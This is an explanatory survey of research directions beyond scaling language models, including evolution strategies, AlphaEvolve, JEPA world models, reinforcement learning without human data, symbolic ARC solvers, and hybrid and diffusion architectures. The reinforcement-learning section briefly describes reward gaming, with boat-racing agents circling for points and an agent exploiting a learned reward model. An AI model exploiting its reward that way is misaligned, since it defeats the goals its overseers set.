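Chaubard and colleagues later compared gradient-free methods with one another, using models of 8.44 million parameters and about 150 GPU-hours each. Their version of EGGROLL reached 3.19 bits per byte on educational web text, and an older method reached 2.89 at best. Splitting the model into two networks that learned separately lowered the loss to 2.54, partly because each network had half as many parameters in which chance effects could occur. This is a large improvement, though all the models were very small.

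### Does evolution find anything different?

Sarkar and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the average update from an evolution strategy approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of parameters, d, grows, provided that the size of the random perturbations, σ, shrinks faster than 1/√d. This makes it less likely that evolution will fulfil one hope for it, which is to find solutions for large networks that gradient descent misses.

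This follows from the distance between the copies and the original network. A list of d random numbers of typical size σ has a length of about σ·√d, so if σ shrinks fast enough as d grows, the copies get closer to the original even though they differ from it in more parameters. Over such a short distance the score changes almost in a straight line, so comparing the copies' scores measures only the slope, which is the gradient. Under some further conditions, the theorem also covers EGGROLL.

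The theorem describes an average over infinitely many copies, which a real population can only estimate, with the noise described above. Where the theorem applies, an evolution strategy therefore approximates the gradient descent step but uses far more computation.

Larger noise can make the update differ from the gradient, but that isn't necessarily an advantage. Kaya and Hashemi built a small mathematical example in which EGGROLL moves away from the best solution, even when it starts very close.

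Experiments on language models also suggest that these methods work less like natural selection than their name implies. Dailey and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles, using 30 copies with added noise at each step. Partway through training, all 30 copies usually scored worse than the original, so there was no fitter copy to select. The original kept improving because the scores still showed which changes did less harm, and averaging the changes gave a useful direction. With less noise, some copies beat the original, but training made less progress.

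Evolution strategies are clearly useful where backpropagation can't calculate a gradient, as with Sarkar and colleagues' integer network, or when training a model so that at least one of several attempts at a problem succeeds. When Sarkar and colleagues trained a model for this second goal, its answers became more varied, whereas training it to succeed on a single attempt made them less varied. The difference came from the goal, not from a special ability of evolution to find unusual solutions.

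In *Position*, Liu, Lang and colleagues (2026) argue that training without gradients is "underexplored, not underpowered". Most researchers randomly change every parameter, so the noise grows with the number of parameters, d. If they varied only a small number r of combinations of parameters, the noise would grow with r instead. Of the ten recent papers that Liu and colleagues reviewed, nine tried to improve the choice of random changes, but only one fully weighed the benefit against the extra trials. None included a baseline that could show whether the method or the task was at fault.

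This is a reasonable case for inexpensive experiments, supported by the gain from splitting a network in two, but not yet for a large pretraining run. A funder would first want to see whether the compute disadvantage against well-tuned backpropagation shrinks as models grow, but the theory predicts it will increase.

### Fine-tuning language models

Evolution strategies work much better on models that gradient descent has already pretrained. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution to adjust every parameter of models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, with only 30 copies of the model per step. They compared it with two forms of reinforcement learning on Countdown, a task in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. One of the two was GRPO, which makes a model more likely to give answers that score better than its other answers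 to the same question. Evolution raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 8.1 to 61.2 percent, compared with 51.3 percent for the best reinforcement learning result.

Other groups found a smaller advantage or none. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested two small models on four tasks in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, and GRPO did better than evolution in seven of the eight comparisons. Their results differ from those of Qiu and colleagues most on the GRPO baseline. For the same Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues reported that GRPO reached at most 14.8 percent on Countdown, while Abdi and colleagues reported 56.4 percent. Evolution reached 37.3 percent in Qiu and colleagues' study and 53.0 percent in Abdi and colleagues'. As with new optimizers, an apparent advantage may come from a poorly tuned baseline.

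Later results are nearly tied. *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports average accuracy on school mathematics problems of 72.1 percent for ordinary evolution strategies, 73.3 percent for GRPO and 73.5 percent for an improved version of evolution strategies that the paper introduces. Evolution can also save memory, because it doesn't store the intermediate results that backpropagation needs.

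The main drawback of evolution is forgetting. Abdi and colleagues trained the Qwen model on Countdown and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. With evolution, Countdown performance nearly stopped improving after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10 percent below its best level. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 steps, evolution had changed the parameters about 1,000 times as much as GRPO. The test covered only one model and one older skill, but a second group found a similar problem and explained it.

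Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, show that most of the movement is a random walk. Parameters that don't affect the task still receive accidental changes at every step, and after T steps the total change has a length of about

α·√(d·T / N)

Their model had about 4 billion parameters, and they trained it for 100 steps on each of four tasks in turn, with 30 copies and an α of 0.00075. The formula's predictions for the total change, 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth, matched the measured values. GRPO's changes were 1.0 and 1.8. The random walk continues after a model has learned the task, which also explains why forgetting continues.

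Over the four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent with evolution and rose slightly with GRPO. Evolution ended slightly ahead on a test of following instructions. Training for 300 steps per task hurt performance on earlier tasks much more than training for 100, so stopping early helps. A larger population also helps, but halving the drift takes four times as many copies.

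Hoy and colleagues also blended the two trained models in different proportions, and the blends worked about as well as the originals. Evolution had moved the weights much further than GRPO and in a nearly unrelated direction, but the two methods had not reached separate kinds of solution.

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) offer an explanation, based on pretraining, for why 30 copies are enough when the step is almost entirely noise. They added random noise to Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters and counted how often it improved performance on a task. The share of helpful changes rose steadily with model size, and random guessing worked in large pretrained models. They tried 5,000 random changes to a model, kept the best 50 versions and combined their answers by vote. This mostly matched or beat GRPO and evolution strategies for the same training compute, but answering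 a question took 50 times as much compute as with a single model, and some of the gain came from better formatting of answers.

Like reinforcement learning, evolutionary fine-tuning thus depends on earlier spending on pretraining. A funder who had judged evolutionary fine-tuning by its performance on small models would have underestimated it.

### Evolving architectures

When researchers use evolution to search for a design, each candidate is a whole architecture or program, and the number of parameters matters less. Scoring an architecture requires training it, and this training uses the most compute.

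In 2019, David So and colleagues at Google evolved a network for translation. They started with a population of transformers and repeatedly picked a few at random, altered the best and discarded the worst. They trained each candidate briefly and gave more training only to those that scored well enough, much as in sequential halving. The resulting Evolved Transformer matched the quality of a large standard transformer with 37.6 percent fewer parameters.

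Two years later, So and colleagues searched at a lower level, changing the basic operations in a transformer's program. The search produced Primer, which got most of its benefit from two small changes. One squared the output of an activation function, and the other mixed each token's signals inside attention with those of the tokens just before it. At 1.9 billion parameters, Primer matched the performance of a standard transformer with about a third of the training compute, and its advantage grew with scale. Allen-Zhu's Canon layers are similar to the second change.

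Both searches started from the transformer and found refinements of it. This shows that evolution can discover changes whose benefit depends on scale, but not that it can produce an advance as large as the one from LSTMs to transformers. Such an advance would probably require many changes at once, and most of the intermediate designs might score worse than the starting point.

### AI-generating algorithms

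In 2019, the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed a much more ambitious search. He argued that researchers pursuing AGI by hand must discover many separate components and then work out how to combine them. His alternative, an AI-generating algorithm, would do both automatically by searching for architectures and learning algorithms and generating the environments in which the resulting systems learn. Clune's main evidence that this could work is that biological evolution, a simple process with no designer, produced human intelligence.

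The third part draws on research into open-endedness, the ability of a process to keep producing new and interesting things without a fixed goal. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that the steps towards a great discovery often look nothing like the discovery. On Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, a picture of a car descended from one that looked like an alien's face. Someone selecting only for resemblance to a car would have discarded the face.

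Clune, Stanley and others tested the idea in a system called POET, which generated obstacle courses for simulated walkers while training the walkers to cross them. It sometimes moved a walker from one course to another. This produced walkers that could handle courses on which training from scratch failed.

If this argument is right, a funder who always drops the lowest-scoring research directions will lose some of the steps that lead to the best methods. But the argument is little help in choosing what to keep, because almost any failing project could be a step towards something. A simulated walker is also far simpler than a system with general intelligence.

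The most serious objection is the amount of compute required. In a 2020 report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution performed the equivalent of about 10^41 FLOP, roughly 10^16 times the compute used to train DeepSeek V4 Pro. If training runs kept growing 4.5-fold a year, they would reach that amount in about 24 years. Clune expected researchers to find shortcuts rather than repeat evolution in full, so the estimate is not a minimum. Even so, the argument from nature shows that the search can succeed without showing that anyone could obtain enough compute to run it.

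### Language models as the source of changes

Language models have since made evolutionary search over programs more efficient. Most random changes to a program break it or do nothing useful, so a search that relies on them wastes most of its trials. A language model has learned from a great deal of code and can propose changes that at least make sense.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses evolution to search for better programs. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier programs from its database and gives them, with their scores, to Gemini, Google's language model. Gemini proposes edits, the scoring program runs the edited version, and AlphaEvolve adds promising versions to the database. It keeps some variety in the database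 so that the search doesn't depend on a single line of descent.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The best general method known before needed 49 and followed from a 1969 discovery. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in about 20 percent. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide, and it cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent by speeding up part of the training software.

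The last result refines the current approach, and its compute-equivalent gain is only about 1.01, though that is worth $1 million on a $100 million training run. AlphaEvolve needs an automatic and reasonably fast scorer, so it suits software and some mathematics. Scoring a new learning method would still require training models, so a language model can reduce the number of bad proposals but can't remove the compute needed to test a good one.

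Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve in two sets of tests. Results got worse without the evolutionary search, and also when the system used only a small language model. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, used smaller language models and needed millions of proposals to evolve short functions. AlphaEvolve needed only thousands and could change whole files of code. Other parts of the system had also improved, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the language model.

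In 2025 Clune and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program and keeps an archive of earlier versions to branch from. Its score on a set of software tasks rose from 20 to 50 percent. It did worse without the archive, which supports the argument for keeping stepping stones. But the language model that wrote the changes stayed the same, and the agent could not have started without it.

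Researchers now also train language models to propose better changes. *Evolution Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models with 2 to 9 billion parameters that learned from records of evolutionary searches on 355 optimization tasks, with another 16 held back for testing. The trained models then guide later searches.

Program evolution is therefore hard to classify as either exploration or scaling. Larger language models give the search better proposals, and some of the search's discoveries make the next language model cheaper to train. But scaling doesn't provide the rest of the search, which includes the scorers, the trial runs and the decision to keep some candidates that don't yet have the best scores.

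## Other alternatives: world models, learning without human data, symbolic search and new architectures

The best recent evolutionary searches use a language model. Researchers also tend to combine other alternatives with the current approach, so an idea can succeed even if the research direction that produced it never becomes dominant. This has happened to different degrees with world models, reinforcement learning without human data, symbolic search and new network architectures.

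### World models that predict abstract states

A model that predicts video pixel by pixel has to predict details that are unpredictable and that a robot doesn't need, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of the scene. An encoder network turns video into lists of numbers called representations. A second network, the predictor, uses the representation of the visible part to predict the representation of a hidden part.

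Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained an encoder with a billion parameters on more than a million hours of video. The loss is

loss = average of |P(E(x)) − Ē(y)| over the hidden patches

Here y is the full clip, x is the clip with patches removed, E is the encoder and P is the predictor. If E also produced the targets and training could adjust them freely, E could give every video the same representation, and every prediction would be perfect but useless. The targets therefore come from Ē, a slowly changing average of earlier versions of E that gradient descent doesn't adjust directly.

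Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of robot video. It learned how each action changes the representation. The robot receives a picture of the goal and chooses its actions as follows:

1. The program samples 800 possible actions.
2. The predictor estimates the representation that would follow each one.
3. The program keeps the actions whose results are closest to the representation of the goal, samples new ones around them, and repeats this for ten rounds.
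4. The robot carries out the best action, looks again and starts over.

The researchers tested the system in two labs whose robots had not appeared in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded actions, after further training Octo on the same robot recordings.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
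| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Each figure is an average of only ten trials per lab, but most of the gaps are too large to be luck. A second rival, Cosmos, generates video of what would happen next. It failed every attempt to pick up and place an object, and it took four minutes to choose an action. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and evaluated ten times as many possible actions, which made it about 150 times faster per action evaluated. But this was the first reported attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

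V-JEPA 2 needed pictures of the intermediate steps to pick up and place an object, and the researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Its predictions also become less accurate further into the future, because each one builds on the last. LeCun criticizes language models for the same problem, and predicting abstract states does not remove it.

The newest system, *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026), jointly trains the representation, the predictor and a policy that proposes actions, instead of training them in stages. It raised the success rate over earlier JEPAs from 28.6 to 89.7 percent on tasks involving a lot of contact with objects, and from 10.9 to 46.2 percent on long tasks. Balestriero describes it only as competitive with established methods of imitating recorded behaviour.

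#### JEPA and language

Chen, Shukor and colleagues (2025), in *VL-JEPA*, ran a well-controlled comparison between predicting representations and predicting words. They trained two models for the same number of steps on the same videos and captions, using the same frozen vision encoder. One model predicted each caption token by token, and the other, the JEPA model, predicted a representation of the whole caption. The two models performed about equally after 500,000 examples. After 15 million, the JEPA model classified videos with 41.0 percent accuracy, against 27.2 percent for the token-predicting model, and scored about twice as high at writing captions. It also had half as many trainable parameters.

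Chen and colleagues attribute this to the many correct ways of describing the same event. If someone switches off a lamp, "the lamp is off" and "the room goes dark" are both good descriptions. A token predictor has to learn the wording of each, while an encoder can give them similar representations.

The full VL-JEPA model, which has 1.6 billion parameters, also beat GPT-4o by 65.7 to 52.0 percent on a test of identifying which action changed one scene into another. But GPT-4o, now an old model, worked from captions written by another model. VL-JEPA chose its answers from a list, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would do at programming or mathematics.

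JEPA has had much less success with text alone. Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, argue that this is because it predicts a single point. Suppose a missing word could be either of two equally likely words, which the encoder represents as 1 and −1. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is 0, which represents neither word and still has an error of 1. The encoder can reduce the error by giving both words the same representation, but then it loses the difference between them. A missing image patch has fewer plausible contents because the surrounding patches constrain it.

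Dinh and Vo trained similar models on 100,000 images and 100,000 sentences. The image model learned useful representations, while the text model's representations became nearly identical to one another. This happened with five different samples of text. The runs were small, and the training schedule was chosen to make the collapse visible. The results count against the simplest version of JEPA, but Dinh and Vo say versions that keep several possible completions distinct might still work. VL-JEPA, for example, used a contrastive loss that pushes different captions apart.

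The JEPA loss seems more useful when added to ordinary language-model training than on its own. In one comparison that Dinh and Vo report, a model trained with the JEPA loss alone scored 0 percent, but adding it to the usual loss raised accuracy from 57.29 to 70.42 percent. *StepJEPA* (2026) applies a similar loss to the steps of a model's reasoning. Its tests used models with 19 million to 124 million parameters, which are too small to show whether the benefit would last at frontier scale.

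World models are still far behind language models in general ability. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". They need far more data to improve, and first-person video of everyday tasks is harder to collect than text.

Language models may also learn world models of their own. Researchers trained a small GPT only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and its internal activity came to represent the board. However, another model that gave nearly perfect driving directions in New York had an internal map full of impossible streets. Learning to predict text can therefore produce a world model, but good predictions don't show that the world model is accurate.

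### Reinforcement learning without human data

Silver and Sutton want a system to learn mainly from its own experience, without first imitating people. Their best evidence is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone.

AlphaZero's network looks at a position and outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. A search uses these outputs to explore promising lines of play. The search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, so the network trains to copy it. Leaving out a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large, the loss for each position is

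loss = (z − v)² − Σ π·ln p

Here z is the game's result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and π is the share of the search spent on each move. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

*Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a proposal for reproducing OpenAI's o1, gives two reasons this kind of learning can surpass learning from human data. Human examples are limited and expensive, while a system can generate as much experience as its compute allows. Trial and error can also find strategies that no expert knows, such as the 37th move that AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, played in a 2016 match.

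A controlled comparison supports the second reason. In 2017, for AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues trained one network on human experts' moves and an identical network by self-play. The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player beat it after less than 24 hours of training.

#### Why other tasks are harder

Go suits this method unusually well. The rules provide a perfect simulator that takes very little compute to run, every finished game has a winner, and the system always has an opponent of its own strength. Even two players who move at random will finish a game, so the system has results to learn from at the start.

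A system that typed programs at random would almost never produce a first working solution to learn from. With 27 possible characters, its chance of typing a particular line of 20 characters is about 2 in 10^29. Many different programs may solve a problem, but they are still a tiny share of all possible strings. Language models overcome this problem through pretraining. A system without human data would need a series of easier tasks leading up to the hard ones, and a person or another program would have to design them.

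Real tasks are also slow. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days. The same number of hour-long attempts at a real-world task, made one after another, would take about 560 years. A simulator would help, but nobody has an accurate one for running a business or treating a patient.

Choosing what to reward is also difficult. Transformer points out that people often work in situations where no move is clearly right and it is hard to tell which action deserves credit for the result. A simple score can also reward the wrong behaviour. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat-racing game learned to go in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

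Silver and Sutton answered part of this in their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience" by proposing rewards based on measurements of the world, such as a person's heart rate or exam results. A second system would learn from the user which measurements matter. This would greatly widen the range of usable rewards, but the second system could also be wrong, and an agent that learns from it could exploit its mistakes, as the boats exploited the points.

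Sutton has since founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed, to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating its approximations of the world. Sutton estimates that language models account for roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he calls catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills during new training, "totally curable".

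The solution would build on continual backpropagation, which regularly resets a few units that contribute little to new random parameters. In 2024 Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of small image-recognition tasks. With ordinary backpropagation, accuracy on each new task fell from 89 percent early on to 77 percent by the 2,000th task, while continual backpropagation preserved the ability to learn. The gain is real, but the networks were small, and losing the ability to learn new tasks is a different problem from forgetting old ones.

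Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, intends to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Its new cofounders include Junhyuk Oh, who led the work on DiscoRL. But no system trained without human data has yet shown general ability comparable to a language model's. The nearest results start from a pretrained model. Absolute Zero (2025), for example, invents its own programming problems, solves them and checks the answers by running code, but it started from a language model trained on human text.

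A more capable method may also be harder to make safe. Marblestone, the former DeepMind scientist, told Transformer that a system that learns entirely from its own experience would probably be harder to align with human values than a language model. Human text gives a language model something close to ordinary human values, which developers can then adjust, while the values of a pure reinforcement learner depend much more on its reward. He thinks the field may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising models of human text first. Language models' advantage is a matter of degree, because they can also learn to exploit a reward, and laboratories are training them with more reinforcement learning. Still, a funder who measures a new method only by its compute-equivalent gain would miss this risk.

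### Symbolic program search

Symbolic search looks for an explicit program that explains a few examples. It is usually tested on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of grids from before and after a change, works out the rule behind the change and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule.

Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, present AlexNot, which has no neural network. It looks for the program that best compresses the examples, so it tries to minimise a total like this:

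total = length of the program + length of the corrections it needs

Suppose a puzzle has three output grids of 10 by 10 cells in ten colours. Listing every cell takes about 1,000 bits. If a 20-bit program that mirrors the input reproduces all three grids without mistakes, it is a far shorter description and probably the real rule. A program that memorised the grids would be no shorter than the list.

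The hard part is finding that program. With 100 possible operations at each step, there are 10 billion five-step programs and 10^20 ten-step programs. AlexNot uses an evolutionary search guided by hand-written pattern-matchers. These cover basic ideas such as movement, counting and sameness, which the puzzles' designers also used.

AlexNot solved 13.33 percent of the public test tasks, using 30 seconds on an ordinary processor for each, which cost $0.000035. The top three entries of 2025 scored 24.03, 16.53 and 12.64 percent on a private set of tasks, according to ARC Prize (2025), which runs the contest. AlexNot might do worse on the private set, because anyone can study the public tasks while designing a solver.

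ARC Prize puts the 2025 winners' cost at $0.20 per task, more than 5,000 times AlexNot's. AlexNot's figure is based on a price of less than half a cent per hour of processor time, which is low, but at ten times that price AlexNot would still be more than 500 times cheaper.

The best language models are far more accurate. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 percent on a set that ARC Prize keeps hidden from the public, at about $14 per task. That is more than six times AlexNot's score at roughly 400,000 times the cost, and Google and its rivals have released stronger models since. AlexNot shows that a little search can achieve a lot on a problem with the right structure, but more search might not close the gap because the number of possible programs grows so quickly with their length.

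Other symbolic systems did worse, even though neural networks guided them. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis describes three months of work on having a language model write programs for the puzzles, which ended with a score of 1.67 percent. In *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge*, Barbadillo (2025) found that training a model during the search beat pure search with the same number of attempts, but the system solved none of the private tasks.

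#### Why combining two systems helped

Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, and the combination scored 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard. That is about 4 points above the 27.64 percent NVARC scored on the 2025 leaderboard. Comparing it with NVARC's 24.03 percent overstates the gain, at 7.5 points, because that score comes from the private set.

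The combination helps because the two systems fail on different puzzles. NVIDIA says it used large language models to create artificial puzzles before the contest, then trained small networks on them. During the contest, these networks trained a little more on each new puzzle's examples. The networks are good at recognising familiar kinds of pattern, while AlexNot can check exactly whether a rule fits every example.

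If AlexNot also solved 13.33 percent of the leaderboard tasks and its successes were independent of NVARC's, the two would together solve about 37 percent. If AlexNot solved only puzzles that NVARC also solved, the total would stay near 28 percent. The actual result lies between these, so the systems solve some of the same puzzles, but each also solves some that the other misses. A team can also add AlexNot to a neural system at almost no cost.

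Case and Danger say they don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. They used a version of AlexNot to recover known equations in physics and biology from sparse, noisy data. For that kind of work, a program people can read and check is worth having even when a language model is more accurate overall.

### Changing attention

Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The model also has to keep stored information about every earlier token in memory. A state-space model avoids both by carrying a summary of fixed size and updating it at each token:

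new state = A × old state + B × new token

Here A controls how much of the old summary remains, and B controls what the new token adds. The computation per token stays the same however long the text is. But a fixed-size summary can't hold everything, a weakness that showed up in Allen-Zhu's artificial tasks.

Hybrid models solve much of this by keeping a few attention layers to look up exact details. In 2024 Roger Waleffe and colleagues, mostly at Nvidia, trained models with 8 billion parameters on the same 3.5 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training each one took about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, far more than the largest language tests of energy-based models used. A pure state-space model matched the transformer on many tasks but did worse on those that required copying, such as finding a number in a phone book. The hybrid beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65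 points.

In 2025, Moonshot AI directly measured the compute-equivalent gain from its Kimi Linear design. The design replaces three of every four full attention layers with layers that need less compute and, like state-space layers, keep a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens. The gain was about 1.16 in a comparison with well-tuned models at several sizes. The design helped more when the model was in use. Only a quarter of the layers store every token, so the model needed up to 75 percent less memory for stored tokens, and it generated text up to six times as fast after a million tokens of input.

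Several companies have released hybrid models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and IBM's Granite 4.0, which all combine full attention with state-space or similar layers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the architectures of their best models, so outsiders can't tell how widely hybrids are used.

The Chinese company MiniMax used a form of attention that needs less compute in seven of every eight layers of a 456-billion-parameter model, but returned to full attention for its next major model, M2, in October 2025. Its engineers said the hybrid had looked as good as full attention in small tests but was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning at larger scale. A funder who relied on the small tests would have missed this scale-dependent loss.

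More radical designs have achieved less. The forum post *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* predicted in 2025, with about 75 percent confidence, that a small model of a new type would match GPT-4's language ability by February 2026. The leading candidate was the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which repeatedly revises its answer and had done well on ARC puzzles with only 27 million parameters. One commenter called existing state-space and diffusion models "sidegrades" to transformers, and others compared the new model to AlphaZero, which is also small and excels at a narrow task.

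The deadline passed without such a language model. When the ARC Prize team replaced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the transformer did nearly as well. Most of the benefit came from repeatedly revising the answer, which other designs can also do.

### Writing a whole passage at once

A diffusion language model starts with a passage in which every token is hidden. It predicts all of them, keeps the most probable predictions, and repeats until the passage is complete. It can fill in several tokens per step, which makes it fast, and it can use words on both sides of a gap. The main changes are to the training objective and how the model generates text, not to the network.

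In tests with equal compute and plentiful data, ordinary language models do better than diffusion language models. In 2024 Shen Nie and colleagues found that diffusion models needed about 16 times as much compute to reach the same loss. Both improved at a similar rate as compute grew, so larger runs would not close the gap.

The result changes when data is scarce. Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues reported in 2025 that ordinary models gain almost as much from repeated text as from new text for about four passes, while diffusion models do so for about 100. With enough passes through a small dataset, the diffusion models reached a lower loss. Each pass hides a different set of tokens from the diffusion model, so it trains on a new task using the same text.

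That advantage may not be specific to diffusion, however. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) traced most of it to randomly hiding tokens, and found similar gains from dropout and stronger weight decay, both standard techniques that ordinary language models can use. A laboratory running out of good text might therefore get much of the benefit without switching to diffusion.

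Researchers have also found a way to avoid the 16-fold penalty of training a diffusion model from scratch. Ant Group made LLaDA 2.0, a diffusion model with 100 billion parameters, by converting an ordinary pretrained language model with further training. In this approach, diffusion is a faster way to use knowledge gained in standard pretraining.

### Do successful alternatives become part of the current approach?

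A laboratory absorbs an alternative most easily when it can change one part of its existing system and keep the rest, for example by replacing some attention layers, adding a JEPA term to the loss or putting a search around a trained model.

| Direction | What language models have taken from it | What remains separate |
|---|---|---|
| World models | An extra loss, in small experiments | Robot control from abstract predictions |
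| Reinforcement learning | A standard training stage | Learning without human data |
| Symbolic search | Running programs to check answers | Search without a neural network |
| State-space models | Layers in several released models | Models without full attention |
| Diffusion | Conversion of pretrained models | Diffusion pretraining from scratch |

Some alternatives also borrow from the current approach and are becoming more like it as they grow. VL-JEPA's predictor starts from layers of Meta's language model Llama 3, although in one test random starting parameters did slightly better at classifying videos and worse at answering questions. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), a world model that generates and reconstructs three-dimensional scenes, is a transformer that combines step-by-step generation with diffusion. World Labs reports that Atlas improves with more training compute and expects this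 to continue.

These cases support the claim, but they come from a biased sample. Laboratories with large budgets mostly test ideas that fit their existing models, so those ideas get the most chances to succeed, while ideas that require abandoning pretraining rarely get a large test. The claim also has clear exceptions, since neural networks replaced statistical methods in translation and the transformer replaced the LSTM. It would become empty if "current approach" just meant whichever approach won.

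Absorption strengthens the case for scaling in one way, because data, chips and pretrained models keep much of their value when a better component arrives. A laboratory can therefore scale now without relying entirely on today's architecture. It can also wait for others to test an idea, but if every laboratory waits, nobody funds the tests, which is the problem in Acemoglu's model.

Absorption also makes exploration more valuable to a funder who wants better methods and doesn't mind who uses them. A small group only has to show that its idea works well enough for a larger laboratory to try; it doesn't have to build a rival to the best language models. A gain of 1.16 would save about $14 million on a $100 million training run. Under the rule from the worked budget, a laboratory with $100 million to spend could justify a $1 million test of such an idea if the idea had more than about a 7 percent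 chance of success.

That calculation favours modest ideas that fit existing models, and laboratories already have good reasons to pay for those. Robot control from abstract predictions and learning without human data are harder to add one part at a time. A public or charitable funder that wants these ideas tested fairly will probably have to pay for the early work itself.

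## Where money and effort go, and what researchers expect

Whether alternatives to scaling need money from outside funders depends on how much they already receive. Nobody tracks spending by research direction, so the evidence comes from paper counts, estimates of laboratories' computing bills and startup fundraising. It suggests that a few alternatives now have plenty of money, while most others have very little.

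### What researchers publish

The best-known measurement of the breadth of AI research is now mainly of historical interest, because its data end in August 2020. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, picked out the AI papers from a public archive of 1.84 million scientific articles. They used a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to appear together, to find more than 550 topics in the abstracts. They then measured diversity in several ways. One of the simplest takes each topic's share of the total, s, and adds up the squares:

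concentration = Σ s²

The figure is 0.25 for four equal topics. If one topic grows to 70 percent and the others shrink to 10 percent each, it rises to 0.52, which means less diversity. Another measure also accounts for how different the topics are. The last, which Martin Weitzman devised for comparing ecosystems, adds up the differences between topics regardless of how many papers each one has.

The diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012 and was roughly flat from 2017, according to the measures that count papers. Weitzman's measure rose earlier and then mostly levelled off too. When Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with other samples and another topic model, some versions showed a decline at the end. There was little firm evidence by 2020 that AI research was narrowing, although it had stopped getting broader.

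Companies' research was less diverse than other research. Klinger and colleagues repeatedly compared samples of 1,000 papers with a company author and 1,000 without, and the company papers scored lower on every measure of diversity. Companies published relatively little on symbolic methods and evolutionary computing, and more on language, vision and the hardware for deep learning. The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Among 188 of them, companies were usually less diverse than other institutions of similar output, but most of the estimates were too uncertain to rule out chance. Some of the institutions with the least diverse research were leading American universities, including MIT and Stanford.

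Company papers were also cited more, averaging 26 citations against 14 for other papers. They still received about twice as many after adjustment for topic, year and number of institutions. Companies may therefore influence the field more than their share of papers suggests, though the study didn't test whether other researchers changed direction because of them.

These measures can mislead a funder interested in learning methods because their topics include applications such as medical scans, law and education. A company that did no medical research would look narrow even if it tried every learning rule. The measures also mostly reflect shares, and a direction can lose share while gaining researchers.

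The rise of language models since 2022 does not seem to have reduced the amount of research on other AI topics. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted 80,814 papers at five leading AI conferences. Fewer than 340 a year had a language-model keyword through 2022, but 3,720 did in 2025. From 2022 to 2025, the total number of papers rose from 8,733 to 19,800. Papers without such a keyword almost doubled, from about 8,400 to 16,100, even as their share fell from 96 to 81 percent. Many of those papers used transformers or other networks trained by gradient descent, so not all of them explored alternatives to current methods.

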